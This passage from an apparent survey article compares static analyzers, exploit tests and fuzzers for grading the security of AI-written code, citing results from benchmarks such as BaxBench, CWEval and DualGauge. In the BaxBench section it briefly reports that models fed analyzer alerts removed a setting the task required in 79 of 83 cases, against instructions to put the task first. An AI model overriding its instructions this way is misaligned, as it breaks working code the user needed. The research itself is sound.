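| BaxBench | 22 of 68 (32.4%) | 35 of 98 (35.7%) | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 90 of 96 (93.8%) | 99 of 115 (86.1%) | 47.6% |

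An analyzer's recall depends on which weaknesses the tasks lead models to write. A benchmark that kept only tasks with analyzer alerts will mostly contain weaknesses that analyzers can detect. Pooling the SecEvalPlus and RiskyPy programs in the table would give a recall of 99 of 311, about 32%, and other mixtures would give almost any figure between 4% and 94%. Recall on one benchmark therefore doesn't show what the same analyzer would miss on different tasks.

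The filter also explains why the analyzers flagged so many secure programs on RiskyPy, where their high recall came from flagging nearly every program. Many of the tasks ask for a program that fetches a web address supplied by the user, and Semgrep has a rule against fetching addresses that the program computes as it runs. Both secure and insecure solutions have to fetch the address, so the rule can fire on either.

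A grader that flagged programs at random would have a precision roughly equal to the share of programs that are insecure. On RiskyPy, 45.5% of DeepSeek's working programs were insecure, so the analyzers' precision of 47.6% was hardly better than chance. On BaxBench, their precision was slightly worse than chance, at 38.6% against 41.0%. On SecEvalPlus it was better than chance, at 75.0% against 62.0%, but they flagged only 12 programs there.

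Much of the trouble on BaxBench came from a single Semgrep rule, which warns against a server that accepts connections on every network address of its machine. The warning is generally sensible, but BaxBench requires this setting because its tests connect from outside the server's container. When Lunghi and colleagues passed alerts back to the models as they wrote code, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions were to put the task first.

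The precision figures for RiskyPy are less certain than the others because its security oracle was a language model. Lunghi and colleagues compared this judge with two human experts on 50 programs. It agreed with one expert on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, while the experts agreed with each other on only 66%. One expert considered 30 of the programs secure and the other only 17. A stricter judge would have counted many of the apparent false alarms as correct. The SecEvalPlus result doesn't have this problem because a program counts as insecure there only if it fails a test.

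These results also apply only to Semgrep and Bandit with their standard rules. CodeQL was too slow to run after every line, and Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that more precise data-flow analysis could change the results.

### CodeQL on known vulnerabilities

In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (September 2026), Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee ran CodeQL's extended security suite on 167 versions of existing Java projects, each with a known CVE. They concentrated on the ten queries that produced the most false alarms. Of the known vulnerabilities, 81 were of a type that these queries cover, and CodeQL found 7 of them (8.6%). The rate may be different for code that a model has just written. Programmers wrote the code in this study, and its vulnerabilities had survived in real projects, perhaps because they were hard to spot.

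Sajadi and colleagues then reviewed 500 false alarms by hand, 50 from each query, and sorted them by cause:

- **A check that CodeQL missed (36.6%).** In the database server Apache Jena, a name from a web request reaches a function that deletes a folder and its contents. CodeQL reported the path, but the program first looks the name up in its own list of datasets and stops if it isn't there.
- **Code that attackers cannot reach (29.4%).** This includes tests, examples and offline tools.
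- **Misjudged trust (27.6%).** In the data platform Apache Kylin, text from a web request influences which file the program copies. CodeQL traced the data correctly, but only administrators can use the function.
- **Locks and sinks (6.4%).** CodeQL warned that the program might not release a lock when it did, or treated a harmless operation as a dangerous one.

The percentages describe a balanced sample, which is not what a developer would see. One of the ten queries, which looks for user input that reaches log files, produced about 60% of the false alerts.

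The Kylin case is the reverse of the invoice shop case. CodeQL has no information about either project's permission rules, so it can raise an alarm where a rule exists and miss a place where one is absent. More precise data tracking would not fix this. Sajadi and colleagues rewrote the queries to recognise the patterns they had found, which removed 81.8% of the reviewed false alarms. But the new queries removed only 15.8% of the full set of results from the ten queries, since many of the patterns were specific to one project. They also lost 7 of the 56 reported paths that led to real vulnerabilities.

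The survey by Hermann and colleagues suggests that researchers seldom check whether an alert matters in practice. Only 11.8% of the papers claim to have found an exploitable vulnerability, and 18.3% report one that the software's developers confirmed or that received a CVE number. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the vulnerabilities analyzers detect are rarely exploitable, but the figures don't establish this, because a paper that makes no such claim may not have tried an exploit. Only 39 papers report recall. The tools also match AI benchmarks poorly, since only 6 of the 246 tools analyze Python, the language of SecurityEval, SecEvalPlus and RiskyPy, compared with 99 for C and C++.

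### Why analyzers are still worth running

An analyzer with low recall misses many vulnerabilities, so an absence of alerts does not prove that code is secure. The analyzer may still be worth using, because it can examine code that is difficult or impossible to test.

Static analyzers are used partly because they can check large amounts of code. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot Generated Code in GitHub* (2023) applied them to Copilot's code in public projects and reported weaknesses of 38 types in 29.6% of the snippets. Testing each snippet with an exploit would have required a working copy of the surrounding project and someone to write the attack. Analyzers miss some weaknesses and flag some safe code, so these results are more useful for locating problems than for measuring how common they are.

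The most frequent weaknesses in that study included the use of insufficiently random values (CWE-330). This flaw is hard to find by running a program. For example, a password-reset code from a predictable generator looks as random and works as well as one from a secure generator. The generator's name appears in the source code, so a static analyzer can tell the two apart with a simple rule.

Tests can also miss flaws in encryption. Many modern schemes need a *nonce*, a number that the program must use only once with each key. With the widely used scheme AES-GCM, an attacker who sees two messages encrypted with the same key and nonce may be able to forge further messages. But a program that reuses its nonce still encrypts and decrypts correctly without crashing, so it would pass an ordinary functional test and a fuzzer that detects crashes.

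*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) reports on 240 encryption programs that three models were asked to write in Rust, of which 56 compiled. CodeQL's security suite for Rust raised only two alerts on the compiled programs, both false. The researchers then wrote nine rules of their own. One rule flags any loop that encrypts data without generating fresh random values, because the program is then probably using the same nonce for every message. The nine rules flagged 57% of the compiled programs, and the researchers found no false alarms.

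That result comes from a small sample, and the same team wrote the rules and judged the alerts. Some of the rules cover problems less serious than a reused nonce, such as careless error handling. Still, CodeQL and the new rules examined the same programs without running them, so the results differed because of what the rules covered. A static analyzer can detect flaws that don't show up in a program's ordinary output, but only if someone has already written rules for them.

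## Grading with exploit tests

An exploit test attacks the running program, so it can expose the missing check in the invoice shop, which a static analyzer is likely to overlook. The tester creates two customer accounts, logs in to one and requests the other's invoice. If the server returns the invoice, the shop is insecure, however its code is written.

### From build to verdict

The grader first builds and starts the program in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. The container protects the tester's machine from the attack, and using a new one for each program prevents damage from one attack from affecting the next result. In CASE-Bench, Yu and colleagues allow five minutes for each program to build and start.

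The grader runs functional tests next, so a shop that refuses every request fails regardless of whether the attack succeeds. The grader then runs the attack and looks for an effect that the test's author chose in advance. Any defence that prevents this effect is acceptable, even if the author had a different one in mind.

The effect a test checks for depends on the weakness. Path traversal (CWE-22) lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by planting a random string on the target system and checking whether the attack can retrieve it. A program is very unlikely to produce that string by accident. *CWEval* (Peng and colleagues) inspects stored data to detect SQL injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. It uses a time limit to detect denial of service and a sanitizer to detect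 out-of-bounds memory access in C. For a missing permission check, the effect is that the attacker performs an action or obtains a document they had no right to.

The test can end in three ways. If the effect appears, the attack succeeded. If the attack runs to the end without the effect, the program blocked it. Any other result is inconclusive, such as when the server runs out of memory or the login step fails before the attack reaches the code it was meant to test.

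### When the attack does not run

An attack has no harmful effect if the program blocks it or if it never runs. Unless the grader confirms that the attack ran, a program can pass just because the test environment is broken. Insecure code can also pass because of an error in the test. *AuraForge* (2026) describes a security test that treated any exception as a blocked attack. One program let a path traversal through and then raised an unrelated error, so it passed the test.

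Benchmarks handle inconclusive results in different ways, and usually under other names. Yu and colleagues run the test again if the infrastructure fails, and give no verdict until it works. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports a separate count of programs that it could not fully assess, because at least one security test did not finish. In one of its experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 BaxBench applications under each of three prompts. The first was the ordinary prompt, the second added security requirements selected for the task, and the third warned about the weaknesses that the exploits target. The published figures correspond to these counts:

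| Prompt | An exploit succeeded | All exploits ran and failed | Not fully assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| With security requirements | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| With a warning about the tested weaknesses | 4 | 17 | 7 |

Of the applications that the grader could assess, 39% were insecure with the ordinary prompt and 17% with the requirements. But the requirements doubled the number that it could not assess, because the stricter applications rejected inputs that the exploits needed. If all the unassessed applications were insecure, the shares would be 50% and 46%, and most of the improvement would disappear. If they were all secure, the shares would be 32% and 11%. Seventeen applications were assessable under both prompts. Four of these were insecure only with the ordinary prompt, and none were insecure only with the requirements. This suggests a real improvement, but with so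 few applications the difference is not statistically significant.

The counts also show that inconclusive results entered the main score. BaxBench counts an application as correct and secure if it passes the functional tests and no exploit succeeds, so an unfinished exploit counts the same as a failed one. With the ordinary prompt, 17 applications received that label, but only 14 had withstood a complete set of exploits. Therefore, at least 3 of the 17 got credit for security even though some test never finished, as did at least 6 of the 23 that received the label with the warning.

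A faulty environment can also make a good program fail. DualGauge's developers reviewed 120 C++ programs that had failed its tests and found that 24 of the failures (20%) were not caused by the model's code. In 22 cases the environment lacked a library the program needed, and the other 2 failures came from the software that runs the programs.

### Where the attacks come from

Experts wrote the attacks for BaxBench and CWEval. CASE-Bench replays recorded attacks on real vulnerabilities. Models wrote the attacks for AutoBaxBench, which von Arx and colleagues produced with their AutoBaxBuilder software. People wrote the tests for DualGauge with help from models.

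| Benchmark | Source of the attacks | Tasks | Languages | Weakness types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Experts | 392 (28 applications in 14 frameworks) | Go, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby, Rust | 13 |
| CWEval | Experts | 119 | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | 31 |
| CASE-Bench | Recorded attacks | 145 | Seven | 28 |
| AutoBaxBench | Models | 560 (40 applications in 14 frameworks) | The same six as BaxBench | 11 |
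| DualGauge | Models and people | 307 | C++, JavaScript, Python | 90 |

#### Experts and a fixed interface

An attack script must send its requests to the right addresses, so BaxBench gives the model a formal description of every web address the application must offer, with its inputs and outputs. The same exploit then works on all 14 frameworks, whether the application is written in Python or Rust. However, each new scenario (BaxBench's term for an application and its tests) takes an expert about three hours to create, according to von Arx and colleagues.

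Tests written by experts contain mistakes too. When von Arx and colleagues compared BaxBench's functional tests with their own, they found two faulty tests and two ambiguous specifications in BaxBench.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, has a published BaxBench score of 56.1% for code that is both working and secure with the ordinary prompt, and 68.6% with the warning about the tested weaknesses. In their 2026 survey, Patir and colleagues report 34.2% for the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, and 41.8% when the same model worked as a coding agent with access to files and a command line.

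CWEval fixes the interface at a smaller scale. Each task gives the name, inputs and outputs of a single function, and the tests call that function directly. To check the tests, Peng and colleagues wrote at least two solutions to every task. The secure solution must pass every test, and the insecure one must pass the functional tests but fail a security test. These solutions show that the task is possible and that the security tests can detect at least one realistic mistake.

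When CWEval appeared in January 2025, GPT-4o wrote working code 80.8% of the time and working, secure code 50.2% of the time. Scores have since risen substantially. As a coding agent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini solved 96.6% of the 119 tasks and solved all but ten securely (91.6%). When it answered the prompt directly, its secure rate was 60.5%. Some of the improvement may come from training on the tasks, which have been public for well over a year.

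Models that answer directly still show a wider gap between working code and secure code. In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published CWEval results for 32 models, each of which wrote 100 programs per task. In all seven model families, the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did, but no family closed the gap. Most models still failed on log injection (CWE-117), which lets an attacker forge log entries, and on HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), which lets an attacker control part of a server's reply.

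#### Recorded attacks

A recorded attack has already worked on real software, so nobody has to argue that the vulnerability is possible. But each attack works on only one project, so the model has to write its code inside that project. Old projects are also hard to get running again. Yu and colleagues chose 236 CVEs as candidates for CASE-Bench, then had to drop 41 because the old code would not build and 30 because the attack no longer worked. This filtering leaves the vulnerabilities that are easy to reproduce.

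*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has 450 tasks, made from 150 scenarios, each in three versions with different amounts of code removed. Of the 247 scenarios that passed its final check, 164 came from CVEs. Each task specifies where the rest of the project and the tests will call the new code, but not the expected results. This makes it less likely that an attack fails only because the code isn't where the attack calls it.

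The final check included two controls for every task. The project with its official fix had to pass both the functional and the security tests, and the project with the code missing had to fail both. The second control is fairly weak evidence about the security tests, because a project with missing code may fail them for reasons unrelated to security. CWEval's insecure solutions are a stricter check, since they work normally and differ from the secure ones only in the security flaw.

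A recorded attack also targets the original programmer's mistake. A model that writes the same feature differently may make another mistake, which the old attack will not trigger.

#### Attacks written by models

AutoBaxBuilder automates the work experts did on BaxBench. GPT-5 directs the process, and four models, including GPT-5, write sample applications for each scenario. GPT-5 then writes functional tests and runs them on the samples. If a sample fails a test, either the sample or the test could be wrong. GPT-5 first repairs the samples using only their error logs, so that it cannot tailor them to a faulty test. It then compares results across all the samples before deciding whether to change a test.

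GPT-5 writes an exploit for each vulnerability it suspects and runs the exploit on a sample. It then makes a matching version of the sample from a description of the flaw, without seeing the exploit. It adds the flaw if the original was secure or removes it if the original was vulnerable. The software accepts the exploit only if it succeeds on the vulnerable version and fails on the secure one. A scenario costs about $4 and takes two hours to generate, and a person needs about 15 minutes to verify it.

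Von Arx and colleagues evaluated these tests by generating new ones for the 28 BaxBench scenarios and running the new and original tests on the same model-written programs. The two sets of functional tests gave the same result for 80.9% of the programs, and both sets produced the same ranking of the models. The security results differed much more. Among programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the machine-made exploits flagged more than twice as many as the original exploits did.

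That difference could mean that the new exploits are better at finding flaws, or that they raise false alarms. The researchers inspected all 71 machine-made exploits by hand and found only one that was unsound. In 11 scenarios, the new exploits tested for the same vulnerability as the experts' exploits but more thoroughly, and in 6 they covered additional types of weakness. This suggests that the new exploits are better at finding flaws, although the researchers' reviewers often disagreed about whether a set of exploits was thorough enough.

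However, among 2,227 working programs, the machine-made tests passed 164 that the experts' exploits had marked as insecure. Most of these programs stored passwords in plain text, which BaxBench checks for but the new tests usually did not. In most of the missed cases, GPT-5 had considered the vulnerability but dropped it while refining the tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the 40 new scenarios in AutoBaxBench, where 83% of its programs worked and 36% both worked and were secure. Its scores on BaxBench were 81% and 60%. The similar functional scores suggest that the new applications were not much harder to build, so most of the extra failures came from security. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 scored around 28%. A benchmark built by a model might favour that model, so the researchers built another 40 scenarios with different models. The rankings were very similar, and they found no systematic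 bias.

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes each task only in ordinary language and sets no fixed interface, so one program may run from the command line while another starts a web server. An AI agent works out how to run each one. It can install missing packages and correct its own launch script, but it may not change the generated code. Three models proposed the tests, and people checked and extended them. Each security test specifies an attack and an outcome the attack must not achieve.

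A program's output alone may not reveal whether it passed an exploit test. In one example, two programs return the same result when an attacker requests a forbidden file, but only one tries to open the file before failing. DualGauge therefore uses a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to decide whether the program passed, based on the code, the attack and a record of the execution.

Patir and colleagues compared this judge with human labels on 307 test results, about half of them from security tests. About 91% of its passes were correct, and it passed about 88% of the tests that should pass. Two larger judges did about equally well overall. Accuracy was lowest for code injection and SQL injection, but there were only five or six cases of each. The researchers add that ambiguous execution records, unusual cases and unfamiliar libraries can make the judge wrong.

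The best result in DualGauge came from OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4, which wrote working and secure code for 24.3% of the tasks in Python, 13.5% in JavaScript and 8.9% in C++. GPT-5 without an agent reached 14.8% in Python. These scores are a weaker measure of security than they appear, because a benchmark that doesn't specify the interface will fail some programs for not matching the one its tests expect. The researchers examined 15 functional failures from models without an agent, and in 14 the program had returned its answer in an unexpected form.

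Models can also write the vulnerable project itself. In *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 353 projects in six languages, planted vulnerabilities of 151 types in them and wrote exploits for those vulnerabilities. The models under test had to find and repair the flaws, and the best model succeeded on 28.33% of the tasks. To check the exploits, the software reintroduced known flaws into the secure version of each project and rejected the task if its hidden tests missed any. The software could revise a failing task up to ten times but was not allowed to weaken the tests.

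### What a successful attack proves

Von Arx and colleagues argue that exploit tests have no false positives, because each successful exploit demonstrates concrete harm. If so, the share of programs that pass the tests is an upper limit on the share that are secure, and adding more attacks could only lower that limit.

This holds only if the observed effect is real harm. The same researchers found that exploits for resource exhaustion (CWE-400) were often spurious, both in BaxBench and in their own tests. These exploits send a program a lot of data and succeed if it uses a lot of memory or processor time, even though the specification didn't include a requirement for how much the program had to handle. The researchers excluded CWE-400 from their main results, so their BaxBench score of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not directly comparable with the published 56.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

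A test can also require more than the absence of harm. In one case from *AuraForge*, the program correctly refused a dangerous file but failed the test because its error message did not contain the expected words. The paper compares two sets of tests on injection tasks. Both caught all 204 vulnerable programs, but one set wrongly rejected 7 of the 51 secure programs, while the other rejected none of them.

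The assumed attacker must also be realistic. An attack that begins with an administrator's password proves little if administrators are already allowed to do everything the attack does. CWEval has a milder version of this problem. It passes hostile input straight to a function, so a successful attack shows that the function is unsafe with such input, but whether an attacker could supply it depends on the program around the function.

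When those conditions are met, a successful attack is better evidence than an inspection of the code. In their survey, Patir and colleagues used language models to check whether working programs followed the recommended defence against each exploit. In 287 cases the program appeared to follow it and the exploit still succeeded. A reviewer looking for input validation would have found it in one such program, which checked the encoding of a value before placing it in a web server's reply. The program was still vulnerable to response splitting because it ignored the control characters that make that attack possible.

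### What a failed attack rules out

A failed attack shows only that the program resists that attack, as CWEval's redirect task illustrates. The function must return a web address if it belongs to a trusted domain, and a safe default otherwise. The paper prints one functional test and two security tests for it. One security test uses a hostile site whose name merely ends with the trusted name, and the other puts the trusted name in the path, after the hostile site's name.

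The five programs that Peng and colleagues used to test CodeQL perform the same check, and all five are insecure. If they were rewritten as functions for this task, the printed tests would give these results:

| How the program checks the address | CodeQL | Printed tests |
|---|---|---|
| The host name contains ".example.com" | Alert | Passes all three |
| The host name ends with "example.com" | Alert | Fails a security test |
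| The host name contains the text stored in `DOMAIN` | No alert | Fails a security test |
| The last two dot-separated parts of the whole address equal "example.com" | No alert | Fails the functional test |
| The last two parts of the host name end with "example.com" | Alert | Fails a security test |

The first program is correct but exploitable. It passes every test because neither security test puts the trusted name in the middle of another host name. The fourth also passes both security tests and is caught only because of an unrelated bug. The tests do catch the third program, which CodeQL misses because of a variable. The benchmark may contain more tests than the paper prints, but *MACGen* (2026) also notes that CWEval focuses on a single trigger for each vulnerability and is not meant to provide full coverage.

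The comparison between AutoBaxBuilder and BaxBench shows the same thing on a larger scale. The machine-made exploits worked on many programs that the experts' exploits had failed to break, and the reverse was true of some others. Anyone who had run only the set that failed would have called those programs secure.

Failed attacks are also hard to interpret because the test gives the same verdict whatever the reason for the failure. In the survey by Patir and colleagues, 1,100 cases withstood the exploit without using the recommended defence. Some had a different defence that worked. For instance, one program confirmed that a file's final location was inside the permitted folder, a method not on the researchers' list. Others may have survived only because the benchmark tried the wrong attack.

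### Weaknesses that are hard to trigger

Some weaknesses, such as predictable password-reset codes and reused nonces, rarely produce an effect that a short test can observe. An exploit for either would need to collect and analyse many outputs. A grader built only from exploit tests will therefore probably miss weaknesses that are hard to demonstrate.

Testers can close part of this gap by checking for a different effect. Passwords stored in readable form do no harm until someone steals the database, so an attack through the website may never reveal them. BaxBench can detect them because its tests have access to the application's database. Inspecting the database stretches the idea of an attack, but the test still checks the running program against a condition chosen in advance. Someone has to think of that condition, and in AutoBaxBuilder the model usually left out the password check.

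Defenders of exploit tests usually argue that a flaw does no damage if no attacker can reach it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) gives this some support. It contains 75 cases in which a scanner reported a known vulnerability in a component that a larger project uses. The vulnerability affected the project in only 22 of them (29.3%). In 38 of the others, the project could never reach the vulnerable code.

Those cases involve existing projects, where someone can trace which code is reachable. But developers may later copy a newly generated function into another program or connect it to the internet, which can make an unreachable flaw reachable. The argument also depends on showing that no attacker can exploit the flaw. VEX-Bench's labels include a reason in each case, such as unreachable code or a safe configuration. A failed exploit test provides no such reason, so it cannot justify dismissing a weakness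 that an analyzer or reviewer has found.

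## Grading with fuzzers and sanitizers

An exploit test tries only the attacks that someone has written. A fuzzer generates its own inputs, often thousands a second, so it can trigger faults that nobody anticipated. But its method of detecting those faults is usually much cruder.

### Harness, mutation and sanitizer

A fuzzer produces strings of bytes, but the code under test may expect input in another form. A harness is a short program that takes each string from the fuzzer, converts it to the form the code expects, and calls the code with it. For the GIF reader in CASE-Bench, a harness could supply the bytes as the contents of a file.

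Nearly all random inputs would fail the reader's first check, because every GIF begins with the same few characters. Many fuzzers therefore start from sample inputs called seeds, such as a few valid GIFs, and mutate them by changing, deleting or copying parts. They also record which edges each input executes, where an edge is a step from one block of code to the next. If a mutated input reaches a new edge, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. This allows inputs to get deeper into the program without the fuzzer needing a description of the file format. If a mutation sets an image's width to zero, the faulty reader divides by zero and crashes.

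Many memory errors don't cause a crash. A C program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer may overwrite something unimportant and still return the right answer. A sanitizer adds checks to the program when it is compiled, and these checks report the bad write as it happens. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, list what the common tools detect:

| Tool | Language | Examples of what it reports |
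|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | C, C++ | Buffer overflows, use of memory after the program has released it |
| MemorySanitizer | C, C++ | Use of memory that the program has not yet filled |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | C, C++ | Integer overflows, misaligned pointers |
| Jazzer (a fuzzer with its own checks) | Java | Unsafe loading of stored objects, injection, runtime exceptions |

The fuzzer supplies the inputs, and the sanitizer or the crash is the oracle. The oracle also works with inputs from other sources, as Sheng and colleagues' system, FuzzingBrain, shows. FuzzingBrain came fourth in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. To prove a vulnerability there, a team had to submit an input that triggered a sanitizer error in a given harness, whether a fuzzer or a language model had produced it. Language models wrote most of FuzzingBrain's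 inputs after studying the code. In the practice rounds, they produced nearly all the proofs, and the conventional fuzzer libFuzzer contributed only one or two.

Running a fuzzer for longer adds inputs but does not change the oracle, so even a year of fuzzing would not expose the invoice shop's missing check. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) makes the same point about privilege escalation, where users gain rights they should not have. Without a check written for that vulnerability, a fuzzer can't detect the attack even when one of its inputs carries it out. Evaluations that score AI agents only by the crashes they cause also miss vulnerabilities that don't cause a crash.

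### Fuzzing code written by models

*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed Java programs that a model had written for 96 algorithm puzzles. The system has a language model write a harness for each program. The model reads the puzzle's limits, such as a list of at most a million numbers, so that the fuzzer doesn't waste time on inputs the puzzle rules out. It also favours inputs that stress the program, such as the largest lists allowed. If the harness doesn't compile, the model gets the error message and tries again.

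Each harness can use four oracles:

- **Timeout:** the program runs for too long, for example in an infinite loop.
- **Crash:** the program fails with an error such as reading past the end of an array.
- **Inconsistent output:** the program gives different answers to the same input.
- **Overflow:** a result shows that a number was too large for its type, as when a sum of large positive numbers comes out negative.

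SAFuzz also predicts which programs are faulty to save time. A classifier combines six measures of a program's size and complexity with eight risk scores from a language model. SAFuzz skips programs with a predicted risk below 30% and divides the time among the rest in proportion to their risk. For example, if it has 120 seconds for three programs with predicted risks of 80%, 40% and 20%, the first gets 80 seconds, the second gets 40 and the third gets none. SAFuzz stops fuzzing a program early if coverage is no longer growing.

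Yang and colleagues tested this on 576 programs, 336 of which had failed the puzzles' official tests. They compared it with fuzzing every program for the same length of time, with an earlier time-saving method called GreenFuzz, and with ChatUniTest, which uses a language model to write unit tests. The counts of clean programs flagged are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Method | Faulty programs found | Recall | Clean programs flagged | Minutes |
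|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatUniTest | 163 | 48.6% | 40 | 68.6 |
| Equal-time fuzzing | 245 | 72.9% | 43 | 336.5 |
| GreenFuzz | 232 | 69.1% | 29 | 242.9 |
| SAFuzz | 226 | 67.3% | 11 or 12 | 141.3 |
| SAFuzz and ChatUniTest | 267 | 79.5% | Unclear | 148.1 |

SAFuzz took less than half as long as equal-time fuzzing but found 19 fewer faulty programs. Its precision was about 95%, compared with 85% for equal-time fuzzing. The 85.7% that the paper calls "precision" is the share of skipped programs that were clean. The last row has no count because the published accuracy for the combination implies about 11 false alarms, but ChatUniTest alone raised 40.

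SAFuzz missed 110 faulty programs. It skipped 33 and fuzzed the other 77 without detecting a fault. Longer fuzzing would probably not have found many more, since the number of detected faults levelled off after about 100 minutes in total. Yang and colleagues suggest that fuzzing mostly exposes failures such as crashes and timeouts, and largely doesn't check whether the answer is right. A program that promptly gives the same wrong answer every time can pass all four oracles. Unit tests check answers, which would explain why adding them caught another 41 faulty programs.

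These figures don't show how well fuzzing detects vulnerabilities in ordinary AI-written code. "Faulty" means a program failed a functional test, and many such faults don't affect security. Half of the prompts also deliberately asked for faults, for example by suggesting an inefficient method. Those prompts produced faulty programs 62% to 95% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 27% to 35% for the others.

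### Code that the harness cannot reach

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code that its harness never calls. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) adds that no method can decide in general whether a piece of code is reachable. Static analysis can give only an upper limit on how much code is reachable.

Sheng and colleagues found that this can be expensive. One project in the contest, the remote-login server Dropbear, had 17 harnesses, and each could be built with three sanitizers, which made more than 50 fuzzers. FuzzingBrain assigned language models to work on each fuzzer, and in one practice round it used up its entire OpenAI budget. The team later found that much of the money had gone to fuzzers that could not reach the vulnerable code with any input.

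For the final, the team limited the models' time on each fuzzer. It also switched off UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer everywhere and MemorySanitizer in projects with more than ten harnesses, because AddressSanitizer had detected most of the vulnerabilities. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the system would miss any vulnerability that only the disabled sanitizers can detect. So a clean result depends on which sanitizers were running and on what the harness called.

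Bugs in code that fuzzers don't reach can go unnoticed for years. OSS-Fuzz, a free service backed by Google, continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes an audit that found 29 new vulnerabilities in one of them, the media framework GStreamer, after seven years of fuzzing. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers. Some projects in the service fail to build and so aren't fuzzed, though their developers may believe they are protected.

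A project's coverage figure can also leave out code that its users run. The PDF library Poppler had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. But the document viewer Evince, which uses Poppler, also comes with a library for the older DjVu format. That library was not in the OSS-Fuzz build and contained a critical vulnerability.

Fuzzers can miss bugs even in code they reach. GitHub gives the example of a web-server function that ran 1,910 times without a failure, although one particular value in a request would make it divide by zero. Coverage feedback doesn't guide the fuzzer toward that value, because the line counts as covered whatever the value is. Limits on input size and running time keep fuzzers from finding other bugs. Triggering one flaw in the XML library libxml2 requires an input of more than 2 gigabytes, but the popular fuzzer AFL limits inputs to 1 megabyte.

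A badly written harness can also cause false positives. If it passes the code an input that the rest of the program would never allow, the resulting crash may not indicate a vulnerability in the program. Yang and colleagues report this problem with harnesses from an earlier generator, OSS-Fuzz-Gen.

Even a genuine crash may not be a vulnerability. In *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked 339 CVEs claimed in 35 fuzzing papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and most of the rest were not yet public. Developers tended to ignore problems such as a memory leak in a program that runs briefly on the user's own machine, where no outside attacker can reach it.

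### What "no crash found" is worth

Some graders treat a run without crashes as a pass. FuzzingBrain accepted certain patches if 60 seconds of fuzzing produced no new crash, and the benchmark AutoPatchBench fuzzes AI-written patches for ten minutes. Statistics can quantify the evidence from such a run, but only for a narrower claim than that the program is secure.

#### Two estimates

Böhme borrowed the first estimate from ecology. A biologist who has caught many insects in a forest may want to know the chance that the next one belongs to a new species. In fuzzing, the inputs are the insects, and the program's behaviours, such as the paths through its code, are the species. If *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, then

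chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Suppose a fuzzer has sent 10,000 inputs to a GIF reader without an error. Each input follows one path, and the fuzzer has seen 200 different paths, 5 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next input follows a new path is 5/10,000, or 1 in 2,000. This is because, if any one of the 10,000 inputs had come last, its path would have been new only if no other input had followed it, which is true of 5 inputs. An error would also be new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one is no higher than the chance that it shows something new.

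The formula works less well when the behaviours are blocks of code, because one input can execute many blocks. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which 4 blocks have run exactly once after 99 inputs, for an estimate of 0.04. The hundredth input then takes a long, rarely used route through the code, which raises the count to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. They instead count the inputs that executed at least one block that has run exactly once. There are 3 in this example, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the original formula's.

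The second estimate uses only the number of inputs. If each input independently has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance that *n* inputs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 clean inputs, we can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3 in 10,000, because if it were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This bound never reaches zero, whereas *f*₁/*n* does once every known behaviour has occurred at least twice.

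Both calculations assume that the inputs are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it chooses new inputs based on what earlier ones did. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the chance of finding a particular error rises as such a fuzzer runs. An estimate that weights early and late inputs equally may therefore be too low.

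#### Why an attacker is different

Both estimates describe the next input from the same fuzzer, but an attacker doesn't have to choose inputs that way. Suppose a program fails only when a 32-bit number in its input has one exact value. A fuzzer that picks this number at random has about 1 chance in 4.3 billion of picking that value each time. A million clean inputs would correctly show that the failure probability is below 3 in a million. But an attacker who reads the code can work out the value and send it on the first try.

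Böhme accepts that the estimate applies only to an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer and no more resources than the tester. It also covers only vulnerabilities that the fuzzer can trigger and the oracle can recognise. For example, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never expose a bug in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low.

FuzzingBrain's results suggest that attackers have better options than conventional fuzzing. Its language models found nearly all the proofs by reasoning about the code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to conventional fuzzing because the team used only libFuzzer, in a minimal setup, and the team believes other fuzzers would have found more.

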